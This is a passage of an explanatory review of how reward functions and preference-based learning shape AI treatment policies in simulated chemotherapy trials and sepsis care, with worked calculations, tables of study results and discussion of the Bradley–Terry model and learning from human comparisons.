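Policy B beats A in 60% of pairings, because 60 of B's patients improve. Policy A beats C in 60%, because 60 of C's patients get worse. Policy C beats B in 64%, because C's cured patients always do better than B's patients, and C's other patients do better whenever B's patient has died. Each policy loses to another, so a program that kept replacing its policy with a preferred one could cycle through all three forever.

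A reward function can't produce such a circle, because it gives each policy an average score, and averages can always be ranked. With scores of −60 for death, −5 for worse, 0 for unchanged, 5 for improved and 15 for cured, policy C would average 3, A 0 and B −21. The pairwise count doesn't measure how bad a death is, so policy B can beat A even though 40 patients die under B.

Elections pose the same problem when voters choose between candidates two at a time, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues borrow their solution from voting theory. A policy that beats or ties with every other is a *Condorcet winner*. If there is none, the best policies are those in the *Smith set*, the smallest group whose members all beat every policy outside it. In the example, this group contains all three policies. To get a complete ranking, they use the *Copeland* method, which ranks policies by how many others they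 beat and always places members of the Smith set above non-members.

A Copeland ranking depends on which policies are compared, so adding a policy that nobody would choose can change how two others rank. Policies A, B and C tie because each beats one of the others. Now add a policy under which every patient gets slightly worse, but less so than the patients who got worse under C. A and B beat the new policy, and C loses to it. B now ranks above C, although C still beats B in 64% of pairings.

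Busa-Fekete and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild mathematical conditions, some random mixture of policies is a Condorcet winner. They treat the choice of policy as a game like rock-paper-scissors, in which no single move is safe but a random choice between them is. In the example, the mixture would assign about 41% of patients to policy A and about 29% each to B and C. No policy wins against this mixture more often than it loses. But about 12% of patients would die under the mixture and none would die under A alone, so a doctor would need a better reason to adopt the mixture than its record in pairwise contests.

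### A race between candidate policies

The program searches for a good policy by a kind of artificial evolution. Each policy is a formula that turns tumour size and toxicity into a dose between 0 and 1, so the program isn't limited to four doses. In every round, it creates seven variations of the formula, keeps the best three and bases the next seven on them. A ranking is enough to pick the best three.

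The program finds them in a *race*. It simulates a few treatment courses for every candidate and estimates how often each candidate beats each of the others. Once the estimates are reliable enough to place a candidate in or out of the top three, the program drops comparisons that no longer matter and runs more simulations for the undecided candidates. Running the same number of simulations for every candidate would waste some on obvious cases and leave too few for close ones.

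The estimates also make good use of each simulation. The 2011 and 2012 experiments paired roll-outs one to one, so ten courses per dose gave ten comparisons. Busa-Fekete and colleagues compare every course of one policy with every course of the other, which gives 100 comparisons from the same 20 courses. These comparisons are not independent, so they are worth less than 100 separate ones. With n courses per policy and an accepted error probability of δ, the true winning rate lies within

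√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the estimate. For 100 courses and an error probability of 20%, the value the researchers used, this is about 0.11. A policy that won 62% of the comparisons would then count as better than its rival. The basic algorithm makes many such judgments at once and has to be stricter with each. With seven candidates and up to 100 courses per policy, the margin grows to about 0.23. Close contests are expensive, because separating a winning rate of 55% from an even contest takes four times as many courses as separating one of 60%.

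Incomparable courses count as half a win for each side. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but every pair of deaths pulls the estimated winning rate towards 50%. If 80% of patients die under each policy, at least 64% of pairs are incomparable. Even if one policy won all the remaining pairs, its estimated winning rate would be at most 68%.

In Busa-Fekete and colleagues' first test on the cancer trial, every method kept fewer than about 20% of patients alive, and they concede that the comparisons were not very informative. Survival in this test isn't directly comparable with the 44% in the 2009 trial, because the hazard constants may differ. They also swapped two coefficients in the equations, so that the tumour affects toxicity more strongly than toxicity affects the tumour.

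This study adds the comparison missing from the earlier ones. It includes the same evolutionary search guided by numerical rewards, SARSA (a standard reward-based method), the label-ranking method of Fürnkranz and colleagues, constant doses and random doses. The researchers trained each learning method 100 times, for up to 10,000 simulated courses, and tested every resulting policy on 300 patients.

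SARSA learned fastest and earned about as much reward as the other methods. The label-ranking method earned less than the other learned policies. With fewer than 4,000 training courses, both preference-based methods kept more patients alive than the reward-based ones. The new preference-based search produced policies that no other method dominated on peak toxicity and final tumour size, with or without death rate as a third criterion.

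They then changed the hazard so that more patients would survive, which made more courses comparable. The two preference-based methods now had better survival than all the others, but earned no more reward than constant or random doses. The researchers conclude that the reward "cannot truly express the real objective" in this test.

The result is strong evidence against this set of scores. If survival matters most, a policy that saves more patients should not score as badly as random dosing. The result is weaker evidence against reward functions in general, because the study didn't try a higher penalty for death. With a penalty of −600 instead of −60, or a reward based only on survival, the reward-based programs might have saved as many patients or more. The preference-based programs had the advantage of a rule that put survival first, and survival was also the measure on which they did best.

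### An expert who compares whole behaviours

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a person make the comparisons. They were working on swarms of small robots, where it is hard to write down a reward for a single robot or show it what to do. Their robot demonstrates a behaviour, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot uses the ranking to find a better behaviour to show next. The expert only has to judge which of two attempts came closer to the goal, and doesn't need to know how to do the task. The researchers tested the method with one robot finding its way through a maze and with two robots that had to coordinate their movements.

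A person can make far fewer comparisons than a coded rule can, so Akrour and colleagues aimed for a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. *APRIL*, a second paper by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), reduced the number further by choosing demonstrations more carefully. Their program considers all the ways of valuing behaviours that fit the expert's answers so far, then searches for the most promising new behaviour, allowing for the chance that the expert will still prefer the old favourite. In tests that included the simulated cancer trial, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy.

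The method needs so few answers because it turns them into numbers. The program describes each behaviour by the share of time spent in each of a set of recurring situations. It gives every situation a weight, and the value of a behaviour is the weighted sum of those shares. The program looks for weights that put the preferred behaviour at least one point ahead in each comparison, with a penalty for any comparison it can't satisfy, and it keeps the weights as small as possible. It can then value behaviours the expert has never seen, which the rule of Cheng and colleagues can't do without simulating and comparing them.

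These weights are finite and can offset each other. If a cancer trial used this method and death was one of the recurring situations, enough time in good health could offset a death. The program would again contain a number for a patient's death, and that number would depend on which treatment courses the expert had compared.

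## Reward functions learned from comparisons of cancer treatments

Akrour and colleagues obtained a reward function from rankings, and other researchers have made this their aim. They estimate a scalar reward from comparisons, then use an ordinary reinforcement-learning program to maximise it. This estimated reward includes a number for a patient's death, unlike the policies that Cheng and colleagues learned without any reward. The designer no longer chooses the number, so it has to come from the comparisons or from assumptions about how people make them.

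### From choices to scores

The usual assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It treats a judge's choice as partly random. Suppose a doctor compares two courses of treatment with returns R₁ and R₂, and p is the probability that the doctor chooses the first. The odds of this choice are p/(1 − p), and the model assumes that their logarithm equals the difference between the returns:

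ln(p / (1 − p)) = R₁ − R₂

Solving for p gives

p = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two courses of treatment have equal returns, the doctor is equally likely to choose either. If one course's return is 1 point higher, the doctor has a 73% chance of choosing it. That chance rises to 95% with a 3-point lead and 99.3% with a 5-point lead.

A program can use this formula to judge how well a reward function fits the doctor's answers. Suppose the current estimate gives the first course monthly rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the second 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The returns are 2 and 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the doctor will choose the first course. The *likelihood* of the doctor's answer is therefore 0.73 if the doctor chooses the first course and 0.27 if the doctor chooses the second. For several independent answers, the program multiplies the likelihoods and adjusts the rewards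 to make the product as large as possible. In practice it minimises the negative logarithm of the product. Choosing the first course would add 0.31 to this quantity, and the less likely choice of the second would add 1.31.

If doctors judge the same pair N times and choose the first course n times, the logarithm of the likelihood is

n ln p + (N − n) ln(1 − p)

This expression is largest when p = n/N, so the best-fitting gap between the two returns is ln(n/(N − n)). If 8 out of 10 doctors prefer the course of a cured patient to that of a patient with a stable tumour, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If 99 out of 100 doctors prefer the stable patient's course to one that ends in death, the gap is ln 99, or about 4.60.

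Both gaps are on the same scale, so a program can trade one against the other. It would choose a treatment that either cures or kills over leaving a patient stable, as long as the risk of death was below 1.39/(1.39 + 4.60), or about 23%. Nobody asked these doctors about risk, so the 23% comes entirely from how often they disagreed.

### A backflip from 900 answers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this approach work with large neural networks. Christiano and colleagues credit Akrour and colleagues with the same basic approach, but earlier programs scored behaviour using features that a person had chosen beforehand. The 2017 program learned to play Atari games from the screen and to control simulated robots. Contractors without special expertise read one or two sentences about a task, then compared pairs of video clips, each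 one or two seconds long. Each comparison took them three to five seconds.

The contractors could also call two clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The program counted an equal pair as half a choice for each clip and discarded pairs the contractors couldn't compare. One network estimated rewards from the answers, while another learned a policy to maximise those rewards. The contractors then judged clips of the new behaviour, so the program couldn't exploit errors in the estimated rewards for long.

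One task was a backflip, and the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward function for it by hand. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the program learned it from 900 bits of feedback from a human evaluator, or about 900 choices between two clips. The method later became a common way to train language models, as Whitfill and Slocum's *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) describes. People choose between two responses to the same prompt, and the program trains the model to produce responses with a high estimated reward.

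Christiano and colleagues changed the Bradley–Terry formula slightly by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because someone who is tired or distracted can choose the wrong video clip however large the difference is. This sensible adjustment has a large effect on comparisons involving outcomes such as death, where nearly everyone agrees.

### Numbers that the choices leave open

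The formula uses only the difference between two returns, so adding 100 to the score of every course of treatment changes no prediction. It also doesn't change how policies rank, because it raises every policy's average equally. Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned rewards to have an average of zero.

Adding a constant to every month's reward is riskier, because it changes how much an early death lowers the return, as it would in the 2009 trial. If doctors compare only courses of equal length, the constant cancels and their answers contain no information about it. Comparisons between courses of different lengths can determine it if the answers include some information about how much better the longer course is.

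Unanimous answers don't determine the size of the gap in reward. Suppose all 100 doctors prefer the stable patient's course to one that ends in death. The likelihood is then p¹⁰⁰, which is 0.51 for a gap of 5 points and 0.995 for a gap of 10. It keeps rising for larger gaps, so no finite gap fits best. If the cured course is still 1.39 points ahead of the stable one, the program would accept up to a 22% risk of death for a cure with a gap of 5, but only up to 6% with a gap of 20.

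Training has to stop at some point, so the program still produces a finite number. Many programs discourage extreme scores by adding a penalty to the loss. If that penalty is half the square of the gap, the best fit for the 100 answers is 3.4 points. If it is a hundred times weaker, the best fit is 7.2, and the accepted risk of death falls from 29% to 16%, although no doctor has changed an answer. A designer who adjusts this setting to make training more stable therefore also changes how heavily a death counts against a treatment.

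Even when doctors disagree, the reward gaps depend on what kind of randomness the designer assumes. The following table uses the earlier answers, in which 8 out of 10 doctors preferred cured to stable and 99 out of 100 preferred stable to dead. The calculation is illustrative and does not come from any of these papers.

| Assumption about the answers | Gap from stable to cured | Gap from dead to stable | Accepted risk of death for a cure |
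|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1.39 | 4.60 | 23% |
| Errors with a normal distribution | 0.84 | 2.33 | 27% |
| Bradley–Terry, with 10% random answers | 1.61 | No finite value | Approaches 0% |

In the last row, random answers alone would make at least 5% of doctors choose death over a stable tumour. Only 1% did, so the fit keeps improving as the gap between the two rewards grows. One contrary answer in 100 therefore gives a finite penalty for death under the first assumption and an unlimited one under the last.

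Doctors may also disagree because they hold firm but different views. If two out of ten doctors prefer a stable tumour to a cure with severe side effects, they may make the same choice every time. The formula would treat their choice as noise and assign the two outcomes similar rewards, even though some doctors think the cure is much better and others think it is much worse.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out in general what can be learned about a reward from each kind of data. It explains that comparisons with this kind of noise carry information about the sizes of differences, while noiseless comparisons carry information only about order. A doctor who never makes a mistake therefore provides less information about the size of the penalty for death than one who sometimes does.

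### The chemotherapy trial with a learned reward

*Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Kamra and Liu, 2021) applied the method to Zhao's simulated cancer patients. Two programs with different policies each treated the same 10,000 training patients, choosing each month from the same four doses as Cheng and colleagues. A coded rule then compared the two courses of treatment for each patient, and a neural network learned monthly rewards from these comparisons. No clinician took part, but the researchers regard the rule as a treatment goal that a clinician or patient would set beforehand. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) later drew preferences from clinical notes instead.

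Xu and colleagues illustrate their approach with two goals. If the goal is to survive, a course of treatment that the patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies, and all other pairs are incomparable. If the goal is to survive with a small tumour, the better of two courses that the patient survives is the one that leaves the smaller tumour. The experiments used the first goal and two variations on the second. One variation compared survivors by the sum of final tumour size and toxicity, while the other kept peak toxicity and final tumour size separate, as Cheng and colleagues had done.

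The table shows averages over ten training runs for most of the methods.

| Policy | Survival | Final tumour size plus toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | 17.8% | 2.23 |
| Best constant dose (0.4) | 19.9% | 2.22 |
| Label-ranking method of Fürnkranz and colleagues | 21.8% | 2.21 |
| Hand-set monthly rewards, following Zhao and colleagues | 18.8% | 2.28 |
| Hand-set reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death | 27.0% | 1.16 |
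| Hand-set weights, best found in a search | 29.0% | 0.66 |
| Learned reward, survival only | 31.5% | 0.46 |
| Learned reward, survival and a low sum | 31.3% | 0.39 |

The learned rewards gave the best results on both measures. The reward of +1 or −1 was already correct for the goal of survival, because only two outcomes counted, as in the earlier sepsis example. The better results therefore don't show that the learned rewards expressed that goal more accurately. Survival must have been lower with the +1 or −1 reward because a single number at the end of treatment is hard to learn from, whereas the learned rewards gave the program feedback every month, much as reward shaping does.

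Other results in the paper support this explanation. When the researchers varied the values for survival and death between 1 and 100, the values that worked best depended on the random starting point of training. All of these values favour the same policy in principle, so the variation must come from the training. Training two programs with the hand-set reward and keeping the better one raised survival only to 27.4%, so the learned reward's advantage doesn't come merely from training two programs.

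The monthly rewards based on Zhao's trial performed worse on average than a constant dose of 0.4. This may be due as much to the learning algorithm as to the −60 and the other scores. In the 2009 trial, Q-learning with those scores had beaten every constant dose. Xu and colleagues used a different algorithm, and survival under these rewards varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points.

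The researchers also tried weighted sums of survival, tumour size and toxicity, and found that many of them reduced side effects but let more patients die. They conclude that hand-set rewards fail to put survival first. But they chose each weight from 1, 2, 4 and 8, which gives 37 different sets of proportions, and survival never had more than eight times the weight of toxicity. A larger weight might have protected more patients. The rule for the learned reward, by contrast, gave survival absolute priority.

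### Two deaths counted as a tie

Most pairs of courses in this study were incomparable, usually because the patient died in both. At first the researchers left these pairs out, as most earlier work had done. Only about 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs remained, and the resulting policy kept few patients alive. The network had also learned arbitrary preferences between deaths. In one example where neither course was better, it gave one of them a 75% chance of winning. When the researchers counted each incomparable pair as half a win for each course, survival rose above 30%.

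This remedy trains the network to treat all deaths as equally bad, including a death in the first month and one in the sixth, because a half-win for each side fits best when the two returns are equal. The rule does not imply this, since it only leaves deaths unranked.

For patients who survive, equal scores can contradict the rule. Consider three courses in which toxicity and tumour size count separately:

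| Course | Peak toxicity | Final tumour size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Course A beats C on both measures, while B cannot be ranked against either. If B's score equals both A's and C's, then A and C must also have equal scores, which contradicts A beating C. If each pair occurs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit places B halfway between A and C and predicts that A beats C about 82% of the time, although A always wins under the rule.

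In the experiment with separate criteria, the learned rewards led to the highest survival of all the methods, but one side effect was milder than with the other methods and the second was worse. Xu and colleagues expected this compromise because the two criteria conflict. The rule did not specify which side effect to reduce at the expense of the other, so the network and its training determined that.

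The same applies to the distance between death and survival. Xu and colleagues found that learned returns were close to zero for courses ending in death and usually much higher for courses the patient survived, which is the right order. But since survival won every comparison with death, a larger distance would fit the comparisons even better. The similar survival rates in the last two rows of the earlier table suggest that the distance was large enough in this simulator to keep the program from accepting more deaths in exchange for milder side effects, though it might not be with a different drug.

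The way the second program chose doses also affected what the network could learn. The policy improved most when both programs trained on the learned reward, less when the second program used a hand-set reward or a constant dose, and least when it gave random doses. Xu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the close competition between two good policies. Comparisons with a poor policy add little information, because nearly any sensible reward function would predict the winner.

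### A second reward for near ties

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, by Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, presents a method for learning two or more rewards, in order of priority, from comparisons. The second reward matters only when two options are about equal on the first. A *tolerance* ε, which works like the slack described earlier, sets how close they must be to count as about equal.

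If one course leads by d on the first reward, the probability that the judge considers it clearly better on that reward is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(d − ε)))

where α describes how consistent the judge is. The same formula with −d in place of d gives the probability that the judge considers it clearly worse. In the remaining cases, the judge moves on to the second reward. In their cancer experiment, the researchers set ε to 0.1 and α to about 22, which gives the following probabilities.

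| Lead on the first reward | Clearly better | Clearly worse | Second reward considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% |

The method can estimate the tolerance together with the rewards, so the designer doesn't have to choose it. But a judge with a tolerance can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, just as the doctor with the one-percentage-point rule could in the earlier example.

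The cancer experiment used a different simulator from Zhao's. At each of 20 steps, a patient either receives chemotherapy or does not. Treatment shrinks the tumour but lowers the white-cell count, the measure of toxicity. Without treatment, the count stays near 8, while constant treatment pushes it towards 2.2. The simulated clinicians aim first to keep the average count above 5, and second to keep the tumour small. Counts above 5 earn nothing extra, so when two courses both meet the first aim, the clinicians prefer the one that keeps the tumour smaller. No patient dies in this simulation, so the experiment doesn't test how to value a death.

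A program acting as the expert compared 1,000 pairs of treatment courses, using the true aims and the formula above. The researchers tested their method against two others. One learned a single reward from the same comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, and the other inferred a single reward from the treatments the simulated clinicians had given. The clinicians followed the best policy half the time and otherwise acted at random. The researchers measured how accurately each learned reward predicted 1,000 new comparisons and how often the resulting policy produced a better course than the clinicians did.

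A control experiment repeated the test with a single scalar as the true goal, giving the average white-cell count a weight of 0.8 and the average tumour volume a weight of −0.2. This shows whether the two-reward method performs better only because it is more flexible.

| Method | Accuracy, two ordered aims | Wins over clinicians, two ordered aims | Accuracy, single scalar | Wins over clinicians, single scalar |
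|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordered rewards | 92.4% | 71.5% | 96.9% | 79.0% |
| One reward from comparisons | 89.1% | 65.7% | 97.0% | 72.8% |
| One reward from observed treatments | 88.1% | 65.6% | 94.5% | 68.2% |
| Policy computed from the true goal | – | 75.1% | – | 74.4% |

The second reward raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points when there were two ordered aims, but didn't raise it when there was a single scalar goal. This suggests that the improvement in the first experiment came from describing the aims better. A designer who doesn't know whether doctors follow a strict priority could fit both kinds of model and check whether the second reward helps predict new answers.

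Part of the 3.3-point gain may come from the two-reward method's ability to learn a ceiling, such as the white-cell count above which further increases don't matter. The single rewards had to be straight weighted sums, which can't include a ceiling. A single reward with a ceiling might have predicted the comparisons nearly as well. It could, for example, add 100 per unit of white-cell count up to 5 and subtract 1 per unit of tumour volume. The experiment didn't test such a reward, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from having two rewards.

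Surprisingly, in the control, the policy from two learned rewards beat the clinicians more often than the policy computed from the true scalar goal (79.0% against 74.4%). This may be because the policy computed from the true goal maximises the average reward, and a policy with a higher average doesn't necessarily win more individual comparisons. Imperfect training could also explain the result.

Hüyük and colleagues also applied the method to real decisions. Using American records of patients waiting for a liver in 2019, they treated each allocation as a preference for the chosen patient over everyone else who could have received that organ. This gave about 2.45 million comparisons from 3,942 livers. They described each match by *need* (how soon the patient would probably die without a transplant) and *benefit* (how many days of life the transplant would probably add).

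The single learned reward made one day of need worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the differences were. The two ordered rewards put need first, with a tolerance of about 64 days. If one patient would probably die more than about two months before another, almost no difference in benefit could outweigh that. For smaller differences in need, benefit could determine the choice. The tolerance is in days, which doctors can discuss, and it comes from actual decisions. But the American system offers livers to the sickest patients first, and the learned priority reflects that practice. The data can't show whether benefit should stop counting at two months.

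### Choosing under risk

Whitfill and Slocum give a more general reason to doubt that comparisons can determine a reward. They prove that no algorithm that learns only which of two responses is better can always find the best language model. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better response to one of them. Two developers could agree on which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so the algorithm would choose the same model for both, even though they prefer different models.

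The same proof applies to dosing policies. Suppose one policy saves the lives of some frail patients and another spares stronger patients some nausea. Doctors would choose the first policy for those frail patients and the second for the stronger ones, whether they think one life outweighs ten cases of nausea or ten thousand. Patient-by-patient comparisons therefore don't show which view a doctor holds, although the choice between the two policies may depend on it.

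The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a difference between two responses from how often people choose one over the other, on the assumption that people agree more often when the difference is large. Whitfill and Slocum argue that this can fail, using two improvements to a response as an example. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would choose the improved response in both cases, so the model would value the two improvements equally. They add that real data usually contain only one judgment of each pair, so the frequency can't be measured.

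Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better response. Five labelers gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that this took 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. In one test, labelers also chose between whole models that differed on three prompts. Training on the amounts selected a model the labeler liked at least as well as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. In full training on the real data, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% against 51.1%). When the researchers gave more weight to pairs with higher amounts, training on the amounts led by about four percentage points, but this measure favours the method trained on them.

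Money is harder to use as a measure of preference in a cancer trial. The labelers only stated what they would pay, and the theory assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same however much a person has already paid. A patient's willingness to pay to avoid death depends heavily on wealth, and some people would give everything they own. Whitfill and Slocum also suggest measuring the strength of preferences through choices between lotteries, which would suit medicine better because doctors already make decisions under risk.

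In a lottery question, a doctor could choose between a stable tumour and a treatment that cures 90% of patients and kills 10%. If the doctor's answers are consistent, seven questions, each halving the remaining range, would locate the break-even risk, the chance of death at which the doctor has no preference, to within one percentage point. That is precise enough if the risk is around 20%, but the penalty for death is about twice as large if the break-even risk is 1% as it is at 2%, so a cautious doctor would have to answer more questions about small risks.

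Comparing courses of treatment after their outcomes are known can't always show which policy has the higher average reward. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one policy has a 10% chance of earning a reward of 1 and otherwise earns nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the average reward but wins only 10% of error-free comparisons. The paper's guarantee that its algorithm finds a good policy therefore depends on the assumption that a policy with a higher average reward also tends to win more comparisons.

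Michael Kosorok, one of the biostatisticians behind the 2009 trial, has joined a project to learn the trial's rewards from comparisons. Yazzourh, Savy and colleagues outline the project in *Construction de récompenses par apprentissage par préférences* (2024). They call the −60 arbitrary and propose to replace it with a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to an expert's preferences. They present the model and the simulator but no results. Their proposed rule differs from that of Cheng and colleagues in one respect, since it ranks the course of a patient who dies later above that of one who dies earlier.

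If the expert follows this rule without exception, they will always choose longer survival, and the comparisons will again set no upper limit on the penalty for death. The choice of questions could therefore matter as much as the number of answers. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (October 2026) studies how to select the comparisons that clinicians should make. Its experiments use simulated clinicians, so it remains to be seen whether real ones would answer such questions consistently.

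## Sepsis treatment: from survival scores to doctors' notes

The programs in the chemotherapy trials could test doses on simulated patients as often as needed. A hospital has only its records, which show what happened to each patient under one course of treatment. These records contain no rewards, so a designer has to score each course before a program can learn from it. Researchers have often done this for sepsis. An influential early design scored only survival, while a 2026 design takes its scores from doctors' notes.

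### Fluids, vasopressors and past patients

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, describes the usual treatment. Doctors first give fluids into a vein to raise blood pressure. If fluids alone can't maintain it, the patient is in septic shock, and doctors add *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can seriously harm the heart and circulation. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

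*Offline* reinforcement learning is learning from a fixed set of past decisions. The records show which patients received which doses and what followed, but the designer chooses the reward. Two designers who score the same records differently may get programs that recommend different doses for the same patient. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) points out that a policy's value would be easy to calculate if doctors could try it on many patients. Researchers who have only records can't run that test, so a poor choice of reward is hard to detect from the results.

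The best-known example is the "AI Clinician", which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It learned from 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a later experiment with the system. The program divided each patient's stay into four-hour periods and assigned the patient to one of 750 states in each. It could choose among 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels.

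A course of treatment scored +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after the onset of sepsis and −100 if not. With only these two outcomes, replacing 100 with another positive number wouldn't change which policy is best. Without discounting, an average return of 60 would mean that 80% of patients survive. But the reward leaves out everything else about the outcome. A patient who needs dialysis for life scores the same as one who recovers fully. The cutoff also means that a patient who dies on day 89 scores 200 points less than one who dies on day 91.

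Komorowski and colleagues estimated that the program's choices were worth more on average than the doctors'. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the program's recommendations. The program generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, according to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*.

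### Points for organ failure

A reward for survival comes only at the end of a course of treatment, which can contain 18 four-hour periods in these records, so other designers have added rewards during treatment. Many base these rewards on the *SOFA score* (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which runs from 0 to 24 and rises as more organs fail. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds its sepsis reward from this score, because doctors can interpret it and it suits a series of decisions better than the final outcome alone.

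*Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a critical review of the field, describes a reward design in which Raghu and colleagues combine the SOFA score with lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same measures but weights them differently.

| | Raghu and colleagues | 2022 design |
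|---|---|---|
| Survival | +15 | +25 |
| Death | −15 | −25 |
| SOFA score rises by 1 | −0.125 | −1 |
| SOFA score stays at 10 for one period | −0.025 | −1 |
| Sharp rise in lactate in one period | Almost −2 | Almost −2 |

In the first design, a one-point rise in the SOFA score lowers the reward by 1/240 of the gap between the rewards for survival and death. In the second, it lowers the reward by 1/50 of that gap, almost five times as much. The 2022 researchers chose their weights after testing several sets. Such tests can show which weights make a program learn well, but not how much organ failure is as bad as a death.

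The lactate term has a flaw like that of the thresholds in the chemotherapy trial. It equals −2 × tanh(change in lactate), and tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty for a large rise is hardly bigger than for a moderate one. If a patient's lactate rises by 4 units in one period, the return drops by 2 points. If it then falls by 1 unit in each of the next four periods, the return increases by about 1.5 points each time, or about 6 in total. The lactate is back where it started, but the return is about 4 points higher. The reward term would therefore favor such a cycle, though this calculation doesn't show that any program learned to cause one.

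Another reward uses the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which combines vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. In the version that Tan and colleagues used for comparison, each four-hour period subtracts the patient's score divided by 20, except the last, which gives −1 for death and 0 for survival. Suppose two patients have a constant score of 10. The first dies after 12 hours, for a return of −2. The second survives 72 hours of treatment, for a return of −8.5. The early death gets a much higher return than the survival because each further period of illness subtracts 0.5, half the penalty for death.

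Designers of these rewards also have to decide what to do when a reward's components conflict. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) notes that preventing further organ damage and preventing death could be competing aims for some patients.

### One hospital database, several policies

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) measured how much the choice of reward matters. They trained the same kind of program on the records of 7,956 patients with sepsis, changing one part of the design at a time. They started with a short-term reward equal to the fall in the logarithm of the patient's odds of dying within 30 days, as estimated by a separate model.

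This reward needs no hand-set points, but its logarithm still determines how much each reduction in risk counts. Reducing a patient's risk of death from 20% to 10% earns 0.81, and reducing it from 2% to 1% earns 0.70. The rewards are nearly equal, although in 100 patients the first improvement would prevent ten deaths and the second would prevent one.

The researchers then tried long-term rewards that combined survival time with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, using a constant to set the balance between them. At every setting, the program recommended high doses of fluid more often than it did with the short-term reward. At one setting, it recommended the maximum dose 40% of the time. The policies also differed considerably between settings.

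The reward wasn't the only choice that affected the recommended dose. When Lu and colleagues left past treatment out of the patient's state, the average recommended fluid dose rose by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1. Repeating the training from different random starting points also produced different policies with similar estimated values, and this variation was greater for the long-term rewards. Some of the difference between rewards may therefore come from unstable training. Even so, a patient's recommended dose would depend on a choice that the researchers could reasonably have made differently.

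Changing the reward can also make a policy look more sensible. When *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) added points for improvements in a mortality index, the program's doses became more like the doctors'. The main change was that it gave less fluid to patients who did not have sepsis.

Luo and colleagues compared ten policies under three rewards: ±100 for survival or death, the SOFA and lactate design, and one based on NEWS2. They ran 17,550 evaluations across several measures and patient groups. A standard deep Q-learning program won most often with the NEWS2 reward, and a more cautious variant won most often with the survival reward. With the SOFA reward, a program that imitated doctors won more often than any of the reinforcement-learning programs. Researchers who tested only one of these rewards could therefore have recommended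 an algorithm that would lose under another.

Yunfan Zhao (2026), who is not the Zhao of the chemotherapy trial, recommends in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* making such comparisons a main part of every study. If small changes in the reward produce very different policies, he writes, the study has "discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner".

### Five grades for a hospital stay

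Tan and colleagues tried to avoid setting points by hand. When a patient leaves hospital or dies, a doctor writes a discharge summary describing the illness, the treatment and the result. The researchers had a language model grade these summaries and used the grades to learn a reward for fluid and vasopressor doses.

Their data came from a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Of 30,594 hospital stays with a suitable summary, 25,370 intensive-care stays had the necessary measurements, and 3,877 of these patients died. For each patient, the program used up to 72 hours of data, from 24 hours before the sepsis diagnosis to 48 hours after. Like the AI Clinician, it divided this time into four-hour periods and chose among 25 combinations of doses.

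The language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the parts of the summary that describe the patient's history, hospital course and condition at discharge. It also received the patient's first SOFA score, the length of the intensive-care stay and whether the patient had needed dialysis. Its instructions defined five grades.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a sudden or early collapse that doctors might have been able to prevent |
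| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible decline |
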